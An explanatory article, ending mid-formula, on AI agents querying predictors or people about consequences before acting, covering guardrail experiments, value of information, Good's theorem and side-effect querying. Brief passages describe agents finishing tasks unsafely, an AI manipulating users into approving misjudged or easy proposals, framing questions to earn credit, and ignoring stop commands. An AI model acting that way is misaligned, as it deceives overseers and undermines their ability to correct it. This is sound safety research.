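# Asking an AI about the consequences of an action before taking it

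## What does it mean to ask about an action before taking it?

An agent is anything that chooses actions and carries them out, such as a person, a robot, or a program that uses a large language model to open files, send messages and run commands. Asking about an action before taking it means getting a description of what the action would cause before deciding whether to go ahead. The agent can then take the action, change its plan or drop it. People often do this, as when an engineer tests a database change on a copy before touching the live system, or a patient asks a surgeon about an operation's lasting effects. The answer can come from another person, a simulator, a model trained to forecast, or the same AI that suggested the action.

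Interface designers call this kind of help feedforward, as opposed to feedback, which comes after the action. *Feedforward in Generative AI* (2025) argues that generative AI systems offer mostly feedback, so people learn what a prompt does by submitting it, looking at the result and trying again. Learning this way is a nuisance when a prompt is badly worded, but much worse when a command deletes a folder.

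Language-model agents can now use such commands, and they do not reliably use them with care. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four of these agents on digital workflows and household jobs. With no forecast to help them, the agents finished between 78 and 99 percent of the household tasks, depending on the model, but the checks confirmed a safe finish in only 20 to 28 percent. Leaving out runs whose safety could not be determined raises that range only to between 23 and 34 percent, so the agents often finished the job unsafely. In the digital workflows, they scored between 64 and 77 out of 100 for keeping within the limits on tools, resources and the flow of information.

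Watching each step as it happens would catch only some harmful actions, because an action can look harmless when the agent takes it but change the environment in a way that causes damage several steps later.

### The loop

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent that is about to publish an aggregate report, one meant to give totals and averages, while the draft still contains private identifiers (names, record numbers and other details that point to individuals). With a query in place, the agent goes through these steps:

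1. The agent proposes a *candidate action*, an action that it has formulated but not yet carried out. Here the candidate is to publish this particular file.
2. Before it *commits*, which means carrying out the candidate in the real environment, the agent sends a *query*: a request for information about the candidate. The query contains the candidate itself, what has happened in the task so far, and usually the rules that the work has to respect.
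3. A *predictor*, the general name for whatever answers with a forecast of consequences, replies that publication would expose the identifiers and that the agent should redact them first.
4. The agent commits, revises the candidate or stops.

If the agent revises its action, it starts the loop again, because a redacted report is a new candidate. In the version of the loop that can block an action, Zhao and colleagues require a new assessment after any change to the tool, its settings or the operation. A forecast about the old draft gives no assurance about the new one. For example, the agent might redact the main text but forget the attached spreadsheet.

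The real environment changes only when the agent commits to an action, so the agent can consider several proposals and forecasts without changing the website. Publishing the report to see who complains would also reveal the consequences, but they would already have happened.

What comes back in step 3 has some structure. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$r = W(x, a, P; h)$$

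where $x$ is the context, $a$ the candidate action, $P$ the set of safety rules and $h$ the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks. $W$ is the *world model*, a predictor that forecasts the next state of the environment. In the tests of forecasting alone, the forecast $r$ had three parts: a verdict on whether the future state is risky, a list of the rules that it would break, and a written reason. The horizon counts recorded actions and starts with the candidate itself. For the report, a forecast with the shortest horizon might cover no more than the upload and the page that results. A longer one would have to take in what the agent does next, such as mailing the link to a list of subscribers.

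A working version of the loop also needs rules for when the agent runs out of queries and when the predictor fails to reply. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm has a separate exit for each case and lets whoever configures the run decide what happens. This choice matters because an agent that publishes whenever the predictor times out will publish without a check when the predictor is overloaded.

### Three questions that sound alike

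"What will happen?" is a request for a forecast, which can be checked against what later happens. "What do you want?" is a request for a preference, and the person who set the task is the authority on that. "May I do it?" is a request for permission, which only someone with the right to grant it can give. People combine these questions in conversation, and "Shall I publish?" can mean all three. But an agent can get a correct answer to one without learning the answers to the others.

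Suppose the agent with the report asks what will happen, and the predictor correctly answers that the page will go live with the names of forty people in an appendix. The agent now knows the consequence but not whether anyone minds, since the forty may be patients or volunteers who asked for credit. The forecast also doesn't establish that the agent has any authority to publish.

Suppose instead that the agent asks the report's owner what she wants, and she replies that she wants only totals, with nobody recognizable. She has described her preference truthfully and completely. But if the agent mistakenly believes the draft already contains only totals, it will still publish the appendix, because it can't learn what is in the file from her answer.

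In another case, the agent asks the owner, who has the right to decide, whether it may publish the report. She says yes without having opened the appendix, so she is approving the report as she imagines it. Her permission is valid, but it leads to a result she would have refused if she had foreseen it.

Ordinary computer security checks only whether an action is permitted. For example, a website checks whether an account has the right to post, whatever the post contains. Zhao and colleagues kept the permissions and tool restrictions of their test environments on both with and without forecasts, so the low safety scores above were measured with those restrictions active.

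The separation is older than current agents. *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides the problem of directing an AI that carries out tasks into several parts. The AI must identify outcomes in which the task counts as done and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to verify, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable. Telling the AI what one wants helps with identifying the goal and judging side effects, but verification also depends on what the plan would do.

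A more troubling problem can arise if the agent searches for proposals that people will accept, because they may approve an action whose consequences they have misjudged. In a discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, one participant worries about a system that correctly predicts that its user will say yes to a proposal that would kill the user. The user agrees so easily because they are mistaken about the proposal. A milder form of this problem doesn't require a superhuman machine. For example, an agent that earns credit for finished reports does better by asking "Shall I publish the finished report?" than by mentioning the appendix.

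### Who asks, and who answers

Three arrangements recur, and they differ in the source of the knowledge. A person can ask the AI that proposes the action, or an agent can ask either a separate predictor or a person.

The idea that a person could question the AI proposing an action owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he sorted hypothetical superintelligent machines by how they take direction. An "oracle" only answers questions. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range aims without waiting for orders. Bostrom suggested that a builder might make a genie show the user a prediction of the main features of the likely outcome and ask for confirmation before proceeding, which he called a "genie-with-a-preview". *Superintelligence 15*, a December 2014 post from an online reading group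 on the book, notes that a sovereign could offer the preview just as well. Bostrom raised the preview to make that point, as part of his argument that genies and sovereigns differ little.

Bostrom also explained why he would not rely on correcting the machine afterwards. A command to stop or undo works when the fault is benign, but if carrying out the earlier command has become one of the machine's own goals, it will ignore the new one. A preview comes before that point, although it depends on the machine describing its plan honestly. Later in the book, Bostrom assigned the forecast to a different machine, an oracle built only to answer questions about what a planned sovereign would do. The human reviewer would have a simple veto, which could be used only a few times before the whole project ended. Bostrom saw drawbacks to previewing the outcome. For example, rival factions might accept a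 wise arbiter in advance but reject it once they could read the verdict. He still judged a preview prudent on balance.

Bostrom's preview combines two of the three questions in one exchange, in which the AI forecasts the outcome and asks for permission based on that forecast. The permission is therefore only as reliable as the forecast, and the reading-group post objects that a preview cannot show what the AI does not know is important.

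An agent can ask a separate predictor without a person present. Zhao and colleagues study this arrangement, with one component proposing actions, another forecasting their consequences and a third scoring what actually happened. The predictor has a separate role but may not be a separate model. In their main comparison, the same underlying language model proposed actions and forecast their consequences by default, and they used a different model as predictor only in additional runs. Sharing a model keeps an experiment clean, but in practice it makes a shared blind spot more likely, since a model that overlooked the names while drafting the report may overlook them again when forecasting what publication would do.

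An agent that asks a person can learn their preferences and get their permission, which no forecast of events can provide. But people are often poor predictors. The report's owner knows whether she wants names in it, but she may not know what the publishing tool does with attachments. Arbital lists being able to query the user before and during a task as one reason an AI limited to specific tasks might be easier to make safe than one with open-ended aims. The entry adds the condition that an ambiguous situation must arise and the AI must recognize it as ambiguous, so an agent that sees nothing odd about the appendix would have no reason to ask.

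The same entry lists "Querying the AGI user" as a separate research problem (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Its difficulties include deciding what to ask first and avoiding manipulation of the person who answers. Manipulation can arise even if the designers intend no harm. Yudkowsky explains in *User manipulation* that if anything an AI wants depends on steps that involve its users, influencing those users becomes, by default, a means to that end. Even an AI that follows instructions will predict more success when its instructions are easier, so it has a reason to influence users to give easy ones. The Arbital discussion also includes a dispute over whether the AI should ask a person at all or predict what the person would answer.

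### Advice, gates and limits

A forecast can enter the decision with more or less force. An *advisory prediction* is one that the agent may request and may ignore. A *gated prediction* is one that the system always obtains and that can block the action. Zhao and colleagues call the two settings Prediction-Informed and Prediction-Constrained. Under the advisory setting, the agent's next choice is

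$$a' = \pi(x, a, r)$$

where $\pi$ is the model that makes the agent's decisions. The forecast $r$ is one more input, and $\pi$ may return the old candidate unchanged. Under the gated setting a further rule, $G$, acts on the forecast:

$$b = G(r)$$

The value of $b$ determines whether the candidate goes through to the environment or back to the agent for revision.

If the prediction is advisory, the agent publishing the report has to think to ask for it, and can still publish after reading the warning about redaction. A gated prediction runs on every eligible candidate, whether or not the agent sees a need for it, and a blocked draft stays offline until a new version passes.

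A gate therefore uses a forecast to decide whether to permit an action, and it needs a standard for that decision. The standard is the rules $P$, which record someone's judgment, made in advance, of what people want. If those rules forbid names in the body of a report but don't mention attachments, the gate can let through an appendix containing names even if the predictor describes it perfectly. A gate can also block an action that the agent has every right to take.

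Designers of software for people face a similar choice. Microsoft's *Pattern 16A*, a guideline on conveying consequences before a user acts, recommends interrupting the user with a dialogue box when the stakes are very high and using a non-interrupting indicator when they are lower. The parallel is loose because a person can usually dismiss the dialogue box and continue, which an agent behind a gate cannot do.

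Either way, queries are limited, and the *query budget* is that limit. A designer may count it in number of queries, money, time, computation or human attention. These units are not interchangeable. A language model can examine one more draft while the report's owner is asleep, which uses computation but none of the owner's attention. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI can check in with its overseer once a day with little burden, but could become very slow if the overseer must understand every internal decision.

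How much of the budget a candidate should get depends partly on whether the agent could repair a mistake. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. Few actions are physically impossible to undo, but many are irreversible in this practical sense. Saving the report to a private folder is easy to reverse. Publishing it is irreversible once readers have downloaded copies. The agent can delete the page in a moment, but that doesn't delete the copies, so the forty people in the appendix can't get their privacy back.

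## When is the answer worth its price?

With a limited query budget, an agent needs a way to tell whether an answer will repay its cost. Decision theorists use the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after the answer rather than before it. The calculation starts by giving each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it is. Weighting the utilities by their probabilities gives the *expected utility* of an action. Without a query, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. With one, it gets the answer, revises its probabilities and takes whichever action then comes out best. Since it can't know the answer beforehand, it averages over the possible answers:

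$$\text{VOI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $y$ ranges over the possible answers, $a$ ranges over the available actions, and $U$ is utility. The query is worth making if this difference exceeds the utility lost by making it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer discussed this quantity in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which later authors cite for its usual name, the expected value of sample information.

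An answer is valuable only when it changes the choice, so even a true and surprising answer can be worth nothing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test language-model agents. A human operator knows facts missing from the agent's records, and a solver labels each fact with its regret, which is roughly what a plan loses by missing it. A good agent asks for the few facts that would change its plan.

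*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps a record of what the user has authorized alongside the agent's beliefs, so a question can also be valuable because its answer changes what the agent is allowed to do. A question can't have positive value if its answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorization, nor the value of any later action.

### A worked example

We can add illustrative numbers to the earlier example of the agent with the aggregate report. Publishing is worth +10 if the report is harmless, which has probability 0.9, and −200 if it exposes private identifiers, which has probability 0.1. Sending the report only to its owner is worth 2 in either case.

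Publishing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so an agent that can't ask sends the report to the owner and gets 2. With a perfect predictor, the agent could publish the harmless reports and send the rest to the owner, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. A perfect answer therefore adds 7.2, and the agent should ask if asking lowers its utility by less than that.

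Real predictors make errors of two kinds. *Risk recall* is the share of harmful actions that the predictor flags as harmful, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags as harmful. Suppose recall is 80 percent and the false alarm rate 10 percent, and imagine 1,000 such reports, 900 harmless and 100 harmful. The predictor raises no alarm on 810 harmless reports and 20 harmful ones, and the agent publishes these. It sends the other 170 to the owner. The average is

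$$\frac{810 \times 10 - 20 \times 200 + 170 \times 2}{1000} = 4.44$$

which makes the answer worth 2.44.

If recall falls to 50 percent, 50 harmful reports get through, and an agent that publishes whenever there is no alarm averages −1.62, which is worse than if it had never asked. An agent that reasons correctly sends every report to the owner regardless of the forecast and gets 2, so the answer is worth nothing to it.

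| Risk recall | False alarm rate | Average if the agent publishes on every "no alarm" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.20 | 7.20 |
| 100% | 10% | 8.48 | 6.48 |
| 80% | 0% | 5.16 | 3.16 |
| 80% | 10% | 4.44 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 10% | −1.62 | 0 |

The recall at which the answer becomes useful follows from the stakes. Publishing beats the safe option only when the probability of harm is below 8/210, or about 3.8 percent. With recall $R$ and a 10 percent false alarm rate, "no alarm" should lead the agent to publish only if

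$$8.1 - 20(1-R) > 2\,[0.81 + 0.1(1-R)]$$

which works out to $R > 0.679$. Below about 68 percent, the agent should do the same thing whatever the predictor reports. Above it, each further percentage point of recall adds about 0.20 to the average, while taking a point off the false alarm rate adds about 0.07. A designer who can improve only one of the two should work on recall here, though with a smaller possible loss the balance could tip the other way.

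In the 80 percent case, asking raises expected utility but also raises the chance of harm from zero to 2 percent. The agent would never publish without a query, but a reassuring forecast can lead it to publish a report that exposes someone. Anyone who finds that risk unacceptable either thinks the loss is much larger than 200 or doesn't want to decide by expected utility alone.

### Good's theorem

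The weak predictor was worth zero, and free information is never worth less than that to an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities by the rules of probability and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Free information raises the agent's expected utility if some possible answer would change its choice.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on many facts about a racehorse to one based on a single fact, when both follow correctly from their evidence. Good's reply was that the bettor expects to choose better with more facts. Let $f(j,k)$ be the amount that action $j$ contributes to expected utility in the case where the evidence turns out to be $k$. An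 agent that chooses without looking must pick one action for every case, and an agent that looks first can pick a different one for each:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked remains free to do what it would have done anyway.

Several people reached the result, or something close to it, before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

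In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms draws the theorem as a graph. It plots the expected utility of the best available action against a probability. The curve lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, and the gap between them is what the agent gains by learning the truth. For the report, the gap is zero when the agent is already certain either way. It is widest, at about 7.7, when the probability of harm is 3.8 percent, where publishing and holding back have equal expected utility. At 50 percent, where the agent is most uncertain about the file, a perfect answer is worth only 4, because the agent would hold the report back even without asking.

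### When the theorem doesn't apply

Good limited his claim to observations whose cost is negligible. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, people commonly defend the theorem by arguing that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. With that cost included, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off. This defence easily handles fees, since an answer worth 2.44 isn't worth buying for 3.

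Waiting for an answer can also make acting less valuable, and even a modest loss can cancel the whole benefit of asking. Suppose that waiting for the 80 percent predictor makes a harmless report worth 7 instead of 10, because readers wanted it this morning, while the safe option keeps its value of 2. The expected utility of asking drops to 2.01, compared with 2 for not asking. The problem is worse when a person has to answer, because someone must be on call before the agent has a question.

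Other failures are harder to describe as costs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, calls the unrestricted conclusion plainly false and examines what the proof assumes. Skyrms lists several of these assumptions, including that the agent is sure it will revise its beliefs correctly after the experiment and then choose the best action. In his example, a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, so he has good reason to decline free evidence.

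Misjudging the predictor does similar damage even without a worm. Suppose the agent believes that recall is 80 percent, perhaps because someone measured it on simpler files, when for this kind of report it is 50 percent. The agent values the answer at 2.44, so it asks, publishes when there is no alarm, and averages −1.62. Even if the query is free, the agent ends up 3.62 worse off than if it had never asked. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what the agent expects given its own beliefs, and here its beliefs about the predictor are wrong. An agent therefore needs a tested estimate of recall for the kind of action it is considering before it can judge what an answer is worth.

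The proof also assumes that getting the answer leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is certain it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. An agent can make the same mistake by opening a single-use login link to see where it leads. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies measurements whose harm comes later, when it is easy to overlook.

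Finally, the theorem depends on which theory of rational choice the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a psychological test has predicted whether a person will take only an opaque box or will also take a transparent one with $1,000 in it. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the test predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by how good the news of taking it would be, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms argues that an evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse a free look inside that box before choosing, because she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there. Savage's theory, which Good used, treats the state of the world as separate from the choice, so it gives her no such reason to refuse.

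### Actions that cannot be undone

Being able to undo an action lowers the value of asking about it first. Suppose the agent could take the report down before anyone read it, so that exposing the identifiers reduced utility by 20 instead of 200. Publishing without a query would then have an expected utility of 7, and a perfect forecast would add only 2.2. With the irreversible loss of 200, the same forecast adds 7.2.

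The agent is 90 percent confident that the report is harmless in both cases, so a rule to ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold would treat them alike. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) replace such thresholds with an explicit comparison between a question's expected gain and the effort it requires of the user. Across 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions required a lot of effort from the user. Their agents ask questions to clarify underspecified requests, not to forecast consequences, but the same calculation applies to both.

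For an agent that reasons correctly, the value of a perfect forecast stops rising once the possible loss passes 70. Beyond that point, the agent would hold the report back if it couldn't ask, so the forecast helps only by letting it publish the harmless reports. It is therefore worth 7.2 whether the possible loss is 200 or 2,000. For an agent that would otherwise publish without thinking, the value keeps rising with the possible loss, and is 20.2 at a loss of 200.

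Irreversibility makes a very good answer more valuable but a mediocre one useless. The predictor with 50 percent recall is worth 0.38 when the agent can take the page down, but nothing when the loss is 200. The recall needed rises with the loss. At a loss of 2,000, it has to exceed about 97 percent before "no alarm" is a reason to publish.

When a decision recurs, irreversibility has a further effect, because trying an action is also a way to learn about it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models an assistant whose user can correct it, and gives an action an information value equal to the expected net reward of acting again after the user's correction. The value of asking beforehand therefore has to be compared with the value of trying the action and being corrected.

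Suppose the agent must handle ten reports made from one template, and either all ten are harmless or all ten are harmful. It can publish one, see what happens and adjust. If a mistake subtracts 20 from the total, this strategy has an expected total of 89.8, and asking a perfect predictor at the start would raise that to 92, a gain of 2.2. If a mistake subtracts 200, trying first brings only 71.8, and the gain from asking rises to 20.2. If the first mistake ended the agent's work, it would have no later reports to apply the lesson to.

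### Paying to see the reward

The early formal model of this problem in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees every reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, drop that assumption. At each step their agent chooses an action and also decides whether to pay a fixed cost $c$ to observe the reward. Its objective over $T$ steps is

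$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left(R_t - i_t\,c\right)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $i_t$ is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 if it didn't. Rewards that the agent never sees still count. The setting resembles a clinical trial in which the treatments are cheap but finding out whether they worked takes expensive tests.

An optimal agent asks when the expected value of sample information exceeds $c$. This value is hard to compute even in a *bandit*, the simple case where the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. An agent that evaluates observations one at a time will therefore assign almost no value to the next one and stop asking too early, even when ten more might have changed its choice.

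The same is true in the publishing example. One answer from the predictor with 50 percent recall is worth nothing. If the agent gets two answers with independent errors and publishes only if neither raises an alarm, the average rises to 2.78, so the two answers together are worth 0.78. This requires the errors to be independent, and they may not be if the agent asks the same model twice.

To keep their agent from stopping too early, Krueger and colleagues estimate how many observations in a row it would take to make the second-best option look as good as the best. The agent keeps querying while the cost of that many observations is less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by stopping now. In bandit simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it held up better when the query cost changed. They also show that some rewards are never worth querying.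 If every route passes through the same state, as every game of chess passes through the starting board, knowing that state's reward can't affect any choice. They describe their tests as preliminary, and in one environment with a high query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well.

In Krueger and colleagues' model, the agent can pay to learn the reward only of the action it is taking at that moment, so it cannot ask before committing. They left questions about hypothetical actions to future work. If the action is irreversible, the answer comes too late to prevent the damage and helps only with later decisions of the same kind.

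Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed why standard exploration methods fail when an agent must give up some reward each time it asks what an action's reward is. One common method is optimism, where the agent assumes that poorly understood actions have high rewards and plans as if that were true. Because it plans as if it already knew the rewards, it has no reason to ask, and it never learns what they are. Schulze and Evans instead had their agent simulate many possible futures, including futures in which it asks and then uses the answer.

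The method worked on small problems but less well on larger ones. On 25 random environments it averaged 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each action the first few times and then stops. On the hardest task, with 250 steps, the method scored 32.9 and the simple rule 42.9. A query is worthwhile only if the agent uses the answer well afterwards, and most simulated futures contain later mistakes that hide the benefit. In one fifteen-round test, 100,000 simulations still led to the wrong conclusion that not asking was better.

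Later work changed what the agent is penalized for. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent loses some of its reward when it observes the state of the environment, much as a doctor pays for a scan before choosing a treatment. Research on *monitored* decision processes drops the fixed penalty. In one environment in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to walk to a button and press it before it can see what any coin is worth. An optimistic agent skips the button and takes the nearer, smaller coin, because both coins look equally good to it.

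Some rewards stay hidden whatever an agent does to observe them. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of three paths, one leading to gold, one to a snake, and one to either a snake or a larger treasure, where the agent can never find out which. Their agent explores until it is confident that it won't see the result, then assumes the worst about that path. They prove a bound on how much experience the agent needs to reach near-optimal worst-case behaviour, and their method learned faster than earlier ones on more than four dozen benchmarks. But the agent rules the path out only after enough attempts, and if the path led to a snake, each attempt did the harm that a forecast would have been meant to prevent.

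## How should a limited number of queries be spent?

An agent with a small query budget has to choose its questions as a set, because one answer may be useful only if the agent also gets another. This is easiest to see when the agent can predict everything its actions will do, and the only thing it doesn't know is which side effects people would mind.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a simulated robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The robot has a complete and correct model of the building, so it only has to ask what its user will allow, not what will happen. The user wants the switch off quickly but hasn't said whether the robot may dirty the carpet, move boxes or open doors. Zhang and colleagues sort these and other *features* into three groups: free features, such as the robot's position, which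 it knows it may change; locked features, which it knows it must never change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

### Side effects worth asking about

Asking about every unknown feature would wear the user out, so the robot first discards the questions whose answers couldn't matter. It starts by planning as if the user allowed everything. The fastest route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The robot then plans again with the carpet locked. The best remaining route moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too. The robot keeps locking combinations of the relevant features until it finds no new ones to add.

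In this building, the search finds four relevant features: the carpet, one door and two boxes. It leaves out another box and another door because the best permitted route avoids them whatever the user says about the other features. The four features can be locked in 16 combinations, and a shortcut lets the algorithm skip 11 of them.

The robot may still have more relevant features than it can ask about. Zhang and colleagues let it interrupt the user once, with a question about at most $k$ features, and choose these by *minimax regret*. Let $u(q,c)$ be the value of the best plan that the robot can safely follow after asking about the features in $q$, if $c$ is the set of features that the user would allow it to change. The maximum regret of $q$ is the most that the robot could lose by asking $q$ when some other query $q'$ of the same size would have served it better:

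$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q'}\,\max_{c}\,\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret. It needs no estimate of how likely the user is to say yes.

### Three plans and two questions

Suppose the agent with the aggregate report has now redacted it properly. It can still send the report to its owner alone, which is safe and worth 2. It also has three plans for releasing the report. It knows exactly what each plan would change, but not which changes the owner would accept.

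| Plan | Value | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace last year's web page and email the subscribers | 10 | Page, email |
| Add the report to a partner's shared folder | 8 | Folder |
| Replace last year's web page without emailing anyone | 6 | Page |

The owner will answer two yes-or-no questions, sent in one message. The best plan needs both the page and the email, but if the agent asks about those two, the owner might refuse both, even though they would have allowed the folder. The agent would then get 2 instead of the 8 it could have had by asking about the folder.

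| Questions asked | Worst case for this choice | Agent gets | Another pair would get | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page, email | Owner allows only the folder | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Page, folder | Owner allows the page and email only | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Email, folder | Owner allows the page and email only | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Asking about the page and the folder minimizes maximum regret. Zhang and colleagues give a similar case with three carpets. A greedy method selects the two carpets that the best route crosses, but replacing one of them with the third carpet gives a lower maximum regret.

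If the agent can estimate probabilities, it can compare expected values instead of worst cases. Suppose the owner would object to the email with probability 0.5, to the folder with probability 0.3 and to the page with probability 0.2, all independently. An agent that asks about the most likely objections first will ask about the email and the folder. Its expected value is 6.2, the same as if it had asked only about the folder, because permission to email is useless without permission to replace the page. Asking about the page and the email gives 6.8, and asking about the page and the folder gives 7.16.

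The agent can do better by waiting for one answer before choosing the next question. Its best first question is then about the page, the change the owner is least likely to mind. If she says yes, it asks about the email next, and if she says no, the folder. This gives 7.64, compared with 7.30 for starting with the email and 7.16 for starting with the folder.

With only one question, however, the folder is the best choice, with an expected value of 6.2 against 5.2 for the page. The right first question therefore depends on how many will follow. An agent that always picks the question that looks best by itself will start with the folder and waste part of its budget. The first question adds 4.2 to the expected value, the second adds 1.44, and a third would add only 0.56, bringing it to 8.2.

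These results depend on how likely the owner is to allow each change. If that probability is 0.95, the best two questions to send together are about the page and the email, which give 9.41, against 7.89 for the page and the folder. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. The greedy method did as well as minimax regret when users nearly always said yes, and the choice hardly mattered when they nearly always said no. In between, minimax regret did better.

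The main test used 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Choosing questions carefully helped most when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all the unknown features, even random questions worked well. A badly chosen question couldn't make the robot less safe, because the robot already had one safe route and changed only what the user had explicitly allowed.

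The method assumes that permissions attach to separate features, but *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) points out that harm can depend on a whole sequence of actions. For example, the owner may accept one email to the subscribers but not five in a week, and a single question about email wouldn't reveal the difference.

### When the agent has no safe plan

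In the example, the agent could always send the report to its owner. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a case with no such fallback. A robot must reach its goal, so standing still doesn't count as a plan, and every route changes something that the user might mind. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can prove that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely.

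The robot now has to minimize the average number of questions it asks, so it needs probabilities. Consider two routes that share one feature, which the user allows with probability 0.5. Each route also changes one feature of its own, which the user allows with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the user refuses it, which rules out both routes. A more obvious rule is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that the user is most likely to allow, but this takes 2.24 questions on average.

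Zhang and colleagues score each question by the progress it can make in either direction. A "no" makes progress by closing routes. A "yes" makes progress by breaking up blocking sets, where a blocking set is a smallest group of features that would close every route if the user refused them all. Here the shared feature forms one blocking set by itself, and the other two features together form the second. The shared feature scores

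$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75$$

because a "yes" breaks one of the two blocking sets and a "no" closes both routes. Each of the others scores $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$.

This score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when a safe plan probably doesn't exist. If the user allows the shared feature with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the score still ranks the shared feature first, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the other two takes 2.09, because if the user refuses both, no safe plan exists. A second score, which estimates how many questions remain, ranks those two first but takes longer to compute. On random layouts with 10 to 14 carpets, both scores came close to the best possible average. Computing the true optimum took about 41 seconds per question with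 14 carpets.

### SafeCommit

Zhang and colleagues' robot has a correct model of the building, but an agent that relies on stored memory may be wrong about the present situation, because a folder's purpose can change and an address can go out of date. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a controller between such an agent and the real environment that allows an action only when the remaining uncertainty can't make it unsafe.

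In their example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a completion note. Its memory holds the folder's path and the recipient's address. Akewar and Ranjan call each safety-relevant reading of the evidence a *world*. In one world, both records are still correct. In another, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would do harm. In a third, someone has planted the address or a newer one has replaced it, so the note would go to the wrong person. The controller proceeds as follows:

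1. It lists possible worlds from the agent's memory, current observations, tool outputs and rules. A language model may suggest some of them.
2. It removes any world that contradicts firm evidence and scores the others by how badly they fit, considering the age and source of each record and whether current tools agree with it. It keeps the worlds that score below a cut-off.
3. It checks each candidate action in every world that it has kept. If an action is safe in all of them, the controller commits to it. If several qualify, it can choose the most useful.
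4. If no action qualifies, it chooses a *probe*, which is a query with few side effects, such as a permission check, a dry run or a question to the user. It adds the result to the evidence and goes back to step 2.
5. It stops when no probe looks worth running or when the budget for probes or time runs out.

The controller sets the cut-off in step 2 by conformal calibration, using past cases where the true world is known. To keep the true world 95 percent of the time, with 2,000 such cases, it sorts the scores of the true worlds and uses the 1,901st smallest.

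In the file example, neither action passes at first, because deletion is unsafe in the second world and emailing is unsafe in the third. Checking who owns the folder could show that deletion is safe, and looking up the recipient could show that emailing is safe. Asking the user "Are you sure?" might settle neither, since the user may not know that the folder has changed.

The controller ranks probes by how far they are likely to shrink the set of worlds that block an action:

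$$\Phi(p) = \frac{\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\mathcal{U}(a)) - \mu(\mathcal{U}'(a))\big]}{c(p)+\epsilon}$$

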